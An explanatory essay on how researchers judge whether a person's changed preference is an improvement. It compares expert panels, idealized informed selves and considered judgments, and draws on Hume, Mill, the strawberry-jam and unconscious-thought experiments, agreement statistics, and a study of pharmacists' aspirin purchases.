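# Expert panels and idealized deliberation as stand-ins for what a person should prefer

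## Why judging a preference needs something to compare it with

People's preferences change when they learn something, think for longer or talk to someone, and researchers in several fields want to know when the change is an improvement. Psychologists ask about taste, economists about shopping, political scientists about votes, and doctors about patients who cannot speak for themselves. Developers of AI systems have lately begun to ask about their users. All of them need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct when they score a person's choice. Nobody can look up the correct answer for a preference, so researchers use a proxy, something they can measure or construct that stands in for what the person should prefer, given their own values.

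Suppose Ruth has two job offers. Job A pays £42,000 for a 37-hour week and is twenty minutes from home. Job B pays £60,000 for a week of about fifty hours and is an hour from home. On Monday morning she prefers A. That evening she spends half an hour with a reflection aid, a chatbot meant to help people work out what they prefer, and by the end she prefers B.

Her switch from A to B doesn't by itself show that her preference improved. She may have forgotten her debts, which B would clear in two years, until the conversation reminded her. Or the chatbot may have kept bringing up salary, or she may have been tired and gone along with it. In each case we would see the same change from A to B, and the same kinds of explanation could account for a switch from B to A just as well.

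Scoring the conversation doesn't settle it either. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) presents a conversational agent that prompts people to elaborate on considerations they have overlooked, including gut feelings, before they decide. *Reflection Before Action* (2025) offers a framework for scoring such reflection by breadth (how many of seven kinds of consideration a person raises) and depth (how far they elaborate on them). These scores describe Ruth's thinking, and she could discuss all seven kinds at length and still pick the wrong job.

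Her acting on the chatbot's suggestion doesn't show that the advice succeeded, either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people said they had followed its advice, but their well-being had risen no more than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Licensed professionals also wrote rubrics for harmful advice, and by those rubrics only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Users also rated whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who followed it gave ratings about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, but the same gap appeared in the hobby group.

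That leaves Ruth's own opinion afterwards, but the conversation may have shaped that too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on recommender systems and targeted advertising, which found that personalised systems can shape users' preferences over time instead of adapting to them. If the chatbot has made Ruth care more about money, she will look back on the switch with approval because of the very preference in question.

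### Three stand-ins for the right answer

An expert panel is a group of people whose knowledge or experience qualifies them to judge, and whose pooled verdict serves as the standard. For Ruth it might be five career advisers. They know how jobs like B tend to turn out and which employers keep their promises about overtime, but they know much less about Ruth. Unless someone tells them to use her priorities and describes those priorities well, they will probably apply their own or those of their profession.

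The fully informed self is Ruth as she would be with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. This standard is attractive because the values are supposed to be hers. But nobody can interview the imagined Ruth, so someone has to specify the idealization, meaning the changes that turn the actual Ruth into the imagined one, and then work out what she would choose. That person's own values can influence both steps.

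A considered judgment is what Ruth actually concludes after more time, information or argument. She makes it herself, using what she has found out and the values she holds by then. A researcher can observe this judgment directly, but has to decide how much consideration is enough. If half an hour with the chatbot counts, then B is correct by definition, because the researcher is comparing a preference with itself. To test the chatbot, a researcher would need a judgment that Ruth reached some other way, such as after a month of talking to friends and visiting both offices.

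### Evidence about a person's good, and what makes it so

Suppose the five advisers all favour A. On a modest reading, their agreement is evidence of which job would be better for Ruth. There is a fact about this, the advisers have a decent chance of spotting it, and she can judge from their past record how far to trust them. A much stronger claim is that their verdict makes A better for her, so there is no further fact for it to get right or wrong. Many philosophers have made this claim about the fully informed self, though hardly anyone would make it about career advisers.

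In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends the strong claim, made by subjective accounts of well-being, that a thing is good for someone because she has the right sort of desire for it. The desire, in his words, "grounds, not merely tracks" her good. Actual desires are poorly suited to this role because people often don't know what their options are like. Sobel's examples are a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and a person who has no wish to eat pineapple only because he has never tasted it. Subjective accounts therefore turn to the desires people would have if they knew what the options were like.

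The philosopher David Enoch objects that there is no good reason for this move, and Sobel reports his argument using the example of a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would have a reason to repair the watch. Similarly, someone who wants to correct Ruth's beliefs before consulting her wishes seems to be treating those wishes as a way to detect something else, which is the modest claim. Enoch concludes that defenders of the strong claim must choose between actual desires, which give absurd answers, and improved desires, which they have no right to prefer. He exempts those who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

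Sobel answers that information matters because a desire is for something. A person who wants pineapple as she imagines it has not yet formed a view about real pineapple. He compares informing her desires to carefully testing which ice cream she likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry and vary the order, and they can do all this without assuming that any flavour is the right answer. These steps help her learn accurately what each flavour is like, and the result still depends on which one she likes best.

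This seems a fair reply in the ice cream case. Ruth's case is harder, because learning what fifty-hour weeks are like might change what she cares about as well as what she believes, and nothing like that happens in the ice cream test.

Whether a verdict is evidence or settles the matter by itself affects how a study should treat disagreement between judges. If the advisers' verdicts are evidence and they split three to two, somebody is mistaken, and asking more advisers may help. If the informed Ruth's verdict settles the matter, and two equally faithful reconstructions of her choose different jobs, no further fact can decide between them. Most studies that score choices against a panel need only claim that the panel's verdicts are evidence. That claim still requires some reason to think that the panel is reliable about what is good for the person, and knowledge of the subject is not enough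 to show that.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about ends

Ruth's decision involves at least two kinds of question. One is whether B will still pay more after train fares. Another is whether the extra money matters more to her than roughly twenty hours a week, counting the commute.

She can leave the question about train tickets to an adviser without much worry. They agree that the contract and the fare would settle it, and if she is wrong, she is wrong by her own standards, since she wanted the money. An adviser with quite different tastes can still read the fare correctly. Nothing comparable settles whether money or time matters more. An adviser who tells her that time matters more is reporting his own priorities or guessing at hers, and his knowledge of the labour market doesn't help with either.

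In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave real people a choice very close to Ruth's. One job paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep, and the other paid $140,000 and allowed six. They asked people which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. Most chose the job they expected to make them happier. But 12% of patients in a Denver waiting room, 7% of a national telephone sample and 23% of Cornell students (leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness) chose the better-paid job while expecting to be happier in the other. Only about 1% in each group did the reverse.

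A missing fact does not explain this well, because the same people gave both answers with the same beliefs about the jobs. They seem to have wanted things besides happiness. Across all the students' scenarios, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped predict choices even after allowing for expected happiness. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students whether any such reversals had been mistakes, only 7% said yes, although 23% thought they might regret them.

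These results call for caution because the choices were hypothetical and asking one person both questions may exaggerate the contrast. When the researchers asked separate groups one question each, the average gap between choice and expected happiness shrank by about a third.

Some versions of the surveys also asked a third question, which job people would *want themselves* to choose, and across all scenarios the answer differed from the predicted choice in 28% of cases. So one person can supply three standards that don't match. Benjamin and colleagues note that economists often assume choices with real stakes reveal what is good for people, while psychologists often equate a person's good with the happiness she experiences, and some psychologists see the gap between choice and happiness as a mistake in choosing. A perfect prediction of Ruth's happiness would be useful to her, but it wouldn't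 answer her question about ends.

The two kinds of question aren't completely separate. How it feels to live on six hours of sleep is a fact, but an adviser can't convey it as he would a train fare. Also, an adviser who gives only facts still chooses which ones to mention.

### Measuring how closely judges agree

When a stand-in relies on several judges, it matters how far they agree. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose two career advisers see the same ten clients, who each face a choice like Ruth's. Each adviser scores job B from 1 to 10 for each client, and a score of 6 or more counts as advice to take B.

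| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1, score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Adviser 2, score | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Adviser 1, advice | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Adviser 2, advice | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |

Percent agreement is the share of clients who get the same advice from both advisers, here seven out of ten, or 70%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains kappa as the agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved, divided by the most they could have achieved. Adviser 1 recommends B to half the clients and Adviser 2 recommends it to eight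 in ten. If they gave advice at random at those rates, both would recommend B 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8) and A 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2), so Pe is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

Kappa can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, so *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests*, a study of patients with back pain, also reports percent agreement. If two advisers each recommend B to nine out of ten clients but disagree about the exception, they agree on 80% of clients. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is −0.11. The score also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a definition in which each judge tosses a fair coin, which fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives the same advice a score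 of 0.6.

Correlation uses the scores instead of the verdicts. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clients who score above one adviser's average also score proportionately above the other's. In the table it is 0.98, even though the advisers reach different verdicts on three clients, because Adviser 2 scores every client about two points higher, and adding a constant to one adviser's scores doesn't change the correlation.

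The intraclass correlation, which can take that gap into account, measures the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between clients. In the table, differences between clients contribute a variance of 5.44, the gap between the advisers 1.99, and leftover noise 0.11. The "consistency" version leaves out the gap and gives 5.44 / 5.55, or 0.98. The "absolute agreement" version includes it and gives 5.44 / 7.54, or 0.72. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency value above the absolute one shows that some judge scores systematically higher or lower than the rest.

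None of these numbers shows that either adviser is right, since two advisers who both overrated salary to the same degree would agree perfectly. Low agreement still matters for accuracy because it limits how well anyone can score against the pooled verdict.

Researchers often attach labels to these values, and here the same two advisers and ten clients get three different labels. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses a scale, which it acknowledges is arbitrary, that labels a kappa of 0.4 "fair". The guideline quoted in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* labels an intraclass correlation of 0.72 "moderate" and one of 0.98 "excellent".

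## Experts on taste: Hume's critics, Mill's competent judges and the strawberry jam experiment

Anyone who uses a panel as a reference standard has to explain why its members deserve trust. This is hard to do for taste, because it is unclear what a judge of wine or poetry could be right about. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the best-known attempt in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

### Hume's true judges

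Hume begins with the common-sense view that a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself, so nobody's pleasure can be mistaken and arguing about taste is pointless. He then notices that people don't stick to this view. To him, ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is as absurd as thinking a molehill is as high as the peak of Tenerife. He thinks we treat tastes as equal only when the works are fairly close in merit.

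Hume compares taste to the bodily senses. A man with a fever doesn't trust his own palate, and we take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight. Similarly, some features of poems and speeches tend to please people, and a person who feels nothing may have a defective response. Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

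The kinsmen have what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient even when it is faint and mixed with others. They would have had it even if nobody had emptied the cask, but they would have found it harder to convince anyone. Literary critics have no physical evidence like the key, so they have to rely on general principles of criticism. A critic shows a doubter a principle, illustrates it with passages that already affect him as the principle predicts, and then shows that it also covers the passage he failed to respond to. The doubter must conclude that the fault is his. This argument is more respectful of him than a plain appeal to authority because it appeals at every step to his own responses.

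Still, the key proved only that the kinsmen had detected leather and iron, which didn't settle whether either made the wine worse. A drinker who enjoyed a hint of iron could accept the kinsmen's findings and ignore their verdict, just as Ruth could ignore the recommendation of an adviser who was right about train fares.

Delicacy is one of Hume's five marks of a true judge. Another is practice in the particular art, including repeated reading of the same work, because the first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides how the parts fit together. The judge must also have compared many works, since someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them. He must be free of prejudice, setting aside any friendship or quarrel with the author and taking the viewpoint of the author's intended audience. Finally, he needs good sense to follow a work's reasoning and see whether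 its parts serve its purpose. Hume thinks very few people meet all these conditions, and concludes that the joint verdict of those who do "is the true standard of taste and beauty".

He could mean either that the verdict is evidence of beauty or that it makes things beautiful. The story of the key suggests the first, since the key was in the cask before anyone tasted the wine. The word "is" suggests the second, stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* says that his archaic terminology invites conflicting readings, and it seems to do so here.

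Hume accepts that even true judges with no defect will sometimes differ because of their temperament or the manners of their age and country. A reader's favourite may be the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. One person enjoys brevity and another a rich, ornamented style. "We choose our favourite author as we do our friend", he writes, and he says that no standard can decide between such preferences. A critic goes wrong here only if he condemns every kind of writing except the one he likes.

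This concession makes it much harder to score people's choices against a panel's. Hume's judges could tell a reader that Ovid and Horace are both better than a forgotten poet, but not which of the two she should prefer. When a reader disagrees with the panel, a researcher would also need to know whether she lacks practice or has a different temperament, which her rating doesn't show.

Hume's own examples give another reason for care. He treats it as obvious that Addison is better than Bunyan, just as Milton is better than Ogilby, but many later readers have ranked Bunyan as high as Addison. He forgives the ancient poets for princesses who fetch their own water, but he will not enter into the feelings of a poet who describes vicious conduct without blaming it. On similar grounds, he says religious bigotry disfigures two French tragedies, while acknowledging that Paris audiences applauded the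 sentiments he disliked. He presents this as a principle about morals in art. A Parisian might have called it the taste of a Protestant country, and Hume's five marks of a good critic don't obviously settle who would be right.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill faced a similar problem in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he claimed that some pleasures are better in kind than others, so that a great deal of a lower pleasure need not outweigh a little of a higher one. To find out which of two pleasures is higher, he proposed asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, whether or not they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is of higher quality. Where the judges differ, Mill takes the majority's verdict as final. He discounts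 the opinion of a fool who thinks himself better off than a dissatisfied Socrates, because the fool knows only his own side of the comparison.

Mill asks much less of a judge than Hume does. His judge mainly needs to have experienced both pleasures and still be able to enjoy them, which makes his test easier to run. A researcher could find a hundred people who have worked both a 37-hour week and a 50-hour week and ask which they preferred, and those people would know something that Ruth doesn't.

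Suppose sixty of them prefer the shorter week. If they differ because some made a poor comparison, Ruth has a reason to side with the sixty. If they differ in temperament, she has learned that the shorter week suits most people and that she may be like the other forty. Hume allowed for this second possibility, but Mill's majority rule doesn't. Mill used the rule to rank kinds of pleasure, not to advise individuals about jobs, so it would be unfair to blame him when a researcher applies it to Ruth and marks her choice wrong because most of the panel chose otherwise.

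Mill also knew that many people acquainted with the higher pleasures drift away from them. He compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies without nourishment, and he suggests that these people had lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower ones. No doubt this happens, but as a general reply it lets Mill dismiss any judge who prefers a lower pleasure, by treating that preference as proof of a lost capacity. To avoid that, he would need separate evidence that the person could no longer enjoy, say, poetry.

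### Choosing the judges, and caring what they think

In Hume, the same difficulty is called the circularity objection. If good poems are the ones that true judges approve, and we recognise true judges by their approval of good poems, then we can't identify either. Hume admits that it is embarrassing to be asked where such critics are and how to tell them from pretenders, but he replies that these are questions of fact. People may argue about whether a particular critic is perceptive or prejudiced, but they can argue with evidence, as they do about other facts, and everyone agrees that perceptiveness and freedom from prejudice are worth having.

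This reply is convincing for some of the marks. An experimenter can test a wine taster's delicacy by putting a trace of iron in one of three glasses, and a critic's biography can show how much practice he has had. Comparison is more troublesome, because Hume wants the judge to know "superior beauties", and someone must already have decided which those are. Hume relies here on the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day, despite changes of government, religion and language that ought to have removed the effects of fashion. Works that last this long provide a starting set that no living critic selected.

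The set isn't completely independent of critics, since teachers and publishers tend to pass on what earlier critics praised. But the circularity is much less direct than it first looked, and that may be good enough for epic poetry. A panel that judges this year's jams or software has no such record of past judgments to use.

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson raised a question he thought more pressing. Even if we have found the ideal critics, why should a person who is not one of them, and who already has things she enjoys, care what they enjoy?

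Levinson's answer also begins with works that have lasted, which people of very different times and places have found rewarding. Ideal critics are the people best able to appreciate these works. When these critics recommend something else, their enthusiasm is a sign that it too can be rewarding, even for a listener who can't yet appreciate it. Like Mill's judges, the critics have known both the easier pleasures and the harder ones, and they wouldn't go back. So a listener who wants more from music has a reason to try what they recommend.

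This seems right, but the reason applies only if she wants more from music enough to spend five years training her ear, and she may not. What would please her after training may also be a poor guide to what she should put on tonight. Training can also spoil pleasures she has now. Hume remarks that a very delicate palate may be "a great inconvenience both to a man himself and to his friends". He thought a delicate taste was always desirable in literature, but not in food and drink. The best-known experiment to score ordinary people's taste against that of experts used strawberry jam.

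### Forty-nine students and five jams

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked whether introspection can make preferences and decisions worse, so they needed a standard to judge them by. Study 1 used a ranking of strawberry jams by trained tasters at *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. The psychologists picked five jams that ranged from good to bad in this ranking and had 49 college students taste them. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their unrelated choice of university major. Then everyone rated the jams.

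The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives a correlation of 0.55 between the experts' rankings and those of students who had not analysed their reasons. For students who had, the correlation was 0.11, which is close to no relationship.

A rank correlation compares the order of the ratings and ignores how far apart they are. For five jams, the calculation squares the gap between the student's rank and the experts' rank for each jam, adds up the squares, divides the total by 20 and subtracts the result from 1. Two invented students show roughly what the reported figures mean.

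| Experts' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of squared gaps | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student without reasons | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Student with reasons | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 0.1 |

The student whose ranking has a 0.6 correlation with the experts' gives every jam a different rank than they do, but she still places their top three above their bottom two. The student with a 0.1 correlation ranks the experts' favourite fourth.

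In Study 2, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose among college courses, asking some to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did. Analysing reasons seemed to draw attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute seemed to make the students' judgments more moderate, so that they distinguished less between the courses. A reflection aid that encourages Ruth to consider everything gives her a worryingly similar instruction to the second one.

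The "experts" in Study 2 were students who had evaluated the courses, according to Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. These judges resemble Mill's more than Hume's, because they qualified by having taken the course. Mill would have wanted each of them to have taken both courses being compared, which course evaluations don't require.

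Wilson and his colleagues explain the results by suggesting that people find it hard to say why they like things. Someone may enjoy a Monet but, when asked for reasons, find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unattractive and that a haystack is a boring subject. She then adopts, at least for a while, the lower opinion that those reasons support. Wilson and his colleagues expect this mainly in people who know little about the subject. In earlier research on politics, unknowledgeable people changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. Hume would probably have welcomed this finding, since he thought a good critic needs practice, which novices asked to analyse jam lack.

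### Did thinking make the students' preferences worse?

Newell and Shanks doubt it, partly because the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written down. Someone who praised a jam for its fruitiness went on to rate it highly. The students therefore seem to have had access to the immediate basis of their ratings. But this is weak evidence against Wilson and Schooler, because their theory predicts the same match. If people adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply, their reasons and ratings will agree even when both differ from what they first felt. The students may also have tried to look consistent for the experimenters.

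A more serious problem is that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to recall the first jam after tasting four others. Relying on memory may have led them to focus on whatever was easy to describe. The MIT Press Reader cites a footnote in the original paper about five participants who gave reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. With so few people, this is only a hint. The groups behind the main result were also small, with about 25 students in each of the two. A larger experiment that varied only when students gave their reasons would show whether analysis or forgetting reduced agreement with the experts.

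But even if analysis did lower agreement with the experts, the students lost something only if the experts' ranking indicates which jam a student would enjoy. Two years later, Wilson and colleagues conceded that their criterion of a good decision was "open to question". They asked what harm there is if the experts prefer one brand and we prefer another.

Students who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the trained tasters (a correlation of 0.55), so perhaps both groups were responding to the same qualities. This is a reasonable defence of the experts, but it makes the unreflective students' liking the standard, because it justifies trusting the experts by their agreement with those students. A researcher could then drop the tasters and ask directly whether people who analyse their reasons end up with things they like less.

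In a 1993 study, Wilson and colleagues showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures. They asked 22 of the women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 to answer questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. In the control group, 20 of the 21 women chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had analysed their reasons.

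An experimenter telephoned the women an average of 25 days later and reached forty of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and what price they would want for it. On a combined scale with an average of zero, the control group scored 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26. The women who analysed their reasons had liked their posters just as much as the other women had at the time of choosing. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the effect of analysing reasons wore off and the women's original tastes returned, leaving some with a poster they no longer wanted.

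This is better evidence than the jam study that analysing reasons can be bad for the person who does it, since the standard was the women's own satisfaction. It is less clear that they were less satisfied because they chose the wrong poster. Among women who took a painting, those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied than those who had not (−0.10 against 0.23), although they had chosen the same kind of poster as nearly everyone in the control group. So analysis may have dampened the enjoyment of good choices too. These subgroups are tiny, and the authors warn that comparisons between them are hard to interpret because the women's own choices determined which subgroup they were in.

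### Counting good points in the "unconscious thought" experiments

The jam study became a popular argument against thinking too much. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues went further and claimed that people make complex choices best when they think about something else. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, describe the Dijksterhuis group's 2006 experiment. Participants read, one at a time, twelve characteristics of each of four fictional cars, such as good fuel economy or a lack of airbags. One car had nine good characteristics, two had six, and one had three. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes while others solved anagrams. The car with nine good characteristics was the choice of 60% of those who solved anagrams and 25% of those who deliberated, the rate expected from guessing.

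Dijksterhuis proposed that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought. Another explanation is that the task was badly suited to deliberation. The deliberators couldn't look at the information again, so they spent four minutes trying to remember 48 facts about imaginary cars. Later research suggested that people need less than a minute to decide in this situation. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn also noticed that the deliberators had done no better than chance in all but one of the studies that found an advantage for distraction.

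The experimenters themselves in effect acted as the expert panel for these cars. They made one car the best by giving it the most good points, which treated every characteristic as equally important. The MIT Press Reader objects that this could make cupholders as important as fuel economy. An invented example with two apartments shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of seven features from 1 to 10.

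| Feature | Importance to Ruth | Apartment A | Apartment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent within budget | 10 | no | yes |
| Short journey to work | 9 | no | yes |
| Quiet street | 7 | yes | yes |
| Balcony | 3 | yes | no |
| Storage room | 3 | yes | no |
| Furniture included | 2 | yes | no |
| Lift | 2 | yes | no |
| **Number of good features** | | **5** | **3** |
| **Sum of Ruth's weights for them** | | **17** | **26** |

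A is the better apartment if we count features, and Ruth makes a mistake if she takes B. But B scores much higher by her own weights. Her friend Tom is well paid and works from home, so he gives the rent a 3 and the journey a 1, and agrees with her on the other weights. For him, A still scores 17 and B only 11. An experimenter who counts features would mark Tom right and Ruth wrong, although each has chosen the apartment that suits them.

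Several researchers therefore asked participants how important each feature was to them. Newell and three co-authors did so in a 2009 paper, in two experiments with apartments and one with cars. According to the MIT Press Reader, most participants in this group of studies chose the option that their own importance ratings predicted, whether they had deliberated, been busy with a puzzle or answered at once, so by that standard the way people thought made little difference. Newell is describing his own research in that summary, and he and Shanks are committed opponents of the unconscious thought theory. In Nieuwenstein and van Rijn's tally, none of the three experiments in the 2009 paper favours distraction, and in one the deliberators were better at telling the apartments apart.

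Personal weights are a clear improvement on counting, but they assume that people can report what matters to them, and Wilson and Schooler argued from the jam study that people are often bad at this. Those who answered at once also tended to follow their stated weights, which is some reassurance because they had little time to construct reasons. But people who rate what matters to them after choosing may adjust the ratings to fit the choice, so a careful experimenter would collect the ratings on a different day.

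Other psychologists kept trying to reproduce the original effect using the experimenters' standard. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn counted 55 published experiments, of which 25 found some form of advantage for distraction, 26 found no clear difference and four found that deliberation did better. In 2008 Acker combined 17 experiments in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* and found little evidence of an advantage. The experiments with significant results had the smallest samples. Supporters of the theory then pooled a larger collection and found a small average benefit, which they said depended on conditions such as the complexity of the choice and the kind of puzzle used as a distraction.

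Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2023, first published in 2015) tested that reply in *On making the right choice*. They set up the conditions that supporters had identified as favourable and recruited 399 psychology students in Amsterdam. Each student chose a car and an apartment, one after deliberating and the other after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. Distraction gave no advantage. In their own meta-analysis, they traced the earlier positive results to studies with too few participants. This is strong evidence against the effect, much stronger than anything available about the jams.

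The Amsterdam study kept the old scoring, in which the best option had nine good points and the runners-up had six. About 60% of the students chose the best option, regardless of how they had spent the three minutes. Some of the other 40% had presumably forgotten which car was which, but others may have remembered and preferred a car with fewer good points because it had airbags.

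## Pharmacists, chefs and dietitians as models of the informed shopper

An experimenter who counts a car's good points has to decide how much each point matters. Some economists have tried to avoid that decision by looking at what well-informed people buy for themselves. A pharmacist with a headache knows what is in the pills, pays for them herself and feels their effects. If other shoppers want the same things from a painkiller as she does, her choice shows what they would buy if they knew as much. Political scientists had already used this kind of comparison to model informed voters.

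These experts are shopping for themselves, unlike the tasters who ranked the strawberry jams, who gave a verdict on what other people should have. The experts are therefore less likely to be applying a professional standard that they ignore at home. But they also choose by their own tastes, which other shoppers may not share. If most career advisers turned out to have jobs like Ruth's job A, that might reflect what they know about long hours, or the sort of person who becomes a career adviser.

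### Paying extra for Bayer

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its store brand, which had the same dose and active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues investigated whether people who pay the extra $4.30 get something for it or are making a mistake.

In their model, a shopper buys the national brand if the extra value she expects from it is at least as large as the extra price, or Δv ≥ Δp. Suppose Bayer costs $4.30 more, and she buys it because she thinks it works faster and is worth $5 more to her. If she would put the extra value at only $1 once she knew what a pharmacist knows, she has lost $3.30. Nobody can observe that true value directly, so the economists infer it from shoppers they assume perceive it correctly. A pharmacist who turns down Bayer shows only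 that its extra value to her is below $4.30. To estimate how much other people lose, the economists needed further assumptions about how tastes vary and how companies set prices.

The data came from a Nielsen market research panel whose members scanned the barcodes of the packaged goods they bought from 2004 to 2011. Two surveys asked panel members about their occupations, and one also asked them to pick the active ingredients of five brands of headache medicine from a list. The average respondent got 59% right, nurses 85%, pharmacists 89% and physicians 90%.

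National brands made up 26% of the average consumer's purchases of headache remedies, but only 9% of pharmacists'. Even 9% may be too high as a measure of what pharmacists want, because stores run out of stock and other household members also shop. In the 12 households where both shoppers were pharmacists, the figure was 1.6%, though these households made only 37 such purchases.

Pharmacists also earn more than most people and may use different stores. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared people who shopped in the same area, at the same chain and in the same quarter, and adjusted for income, education, age, race, household composition and home ownership. They grouped products that matched on every attribute Nielsen recorded except brand and package size. After these adjustments, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than people outside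 health care. Shoppers who could name every active ingredient were 19 points more likely to buy it than those who could name none.

The economists made a similar comparison for salt, sugar and baking soda, using chefs as the experts. Chefs bought store brands 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average consumer. National brands' share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who were not chefs.

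### Do the experts want the same things?

These comparisons measure mistakes only if experts and other people with the same recorded traits have the same tastes. This assumption looks safest for aspirin, where the active ingredient and dose are identical, but it is still needed there. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) point out in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* that if the tablets were identical in every way that matters to anyone, economists wouldn't need pharmacists, since anybody who paid extra would be wasting money. Comparing shoppers with pharmacists is informative only if the brands might differ in some way that the data don't record, and then the economist has to assume that pharmacists value that difference as much as everyone else does.

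Reliability is one such difference. In 2006 a manufacturer recalled store-brand acetaminophen because some pills could contain metal fragments, and pharmacists are unlikely to mind this less than other people do. Bronnenberg and colleagues argue that physicians probably care more than average about the quality of their medicine. If so, their tastes would push them towards national brands and hide part of the effect of their knowledge.

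The assumption is less convincing when shoppers take comfort in a familiar brand. A pharmacist who handles generic drugs all day may get no comfort from the name Bayer, while a shopper whose parents always gave her Bayer may feel better for taking it. Some of her pain relief may even come from believing in the brand, since painkillers are known to have placebo effects of this kind. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves these effects out. If a pharmacist persuaded this shopper that the tablets were the same, she would save $4.30, but her headache might not go away.

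Several checks support the idea that knowledge drives the pharmacists' choices. Free samples or staff discounts don't seem to be responsible, because the gap was still 14 points among shoppers who weren't working. Health professionals and other people also made similar choices between tablets and gelcaps and between active ingredients, which suggests that their tastes in painkillers are otherwise alike. When the economists looked only at shoppers who knew all the ingredients and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe, the gap between pharmacists or physicians and everyone else fell from 15 points to 3, too small to distinguish from zero. This last result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because believing that the store brand is just as safe is already most of the reason to buy it.

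Purchases of salt and sugar provide a better test, because pharmacists who were simply thrifty or indifferent to brands would also buy more store-brand sugar, and they don't. Chefs do less well on the equivalent test. They were 11 points more likely than similar people to buy store-brand headache remedies, almost as large as the 12-point difference for pantry staples, although culinary training doesn't cover medicines. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over from one kind of product to another. Alternatively, chefs may care less about brands in general, in which case their knowledge of pantry staples explains only part of the 12-point difference.

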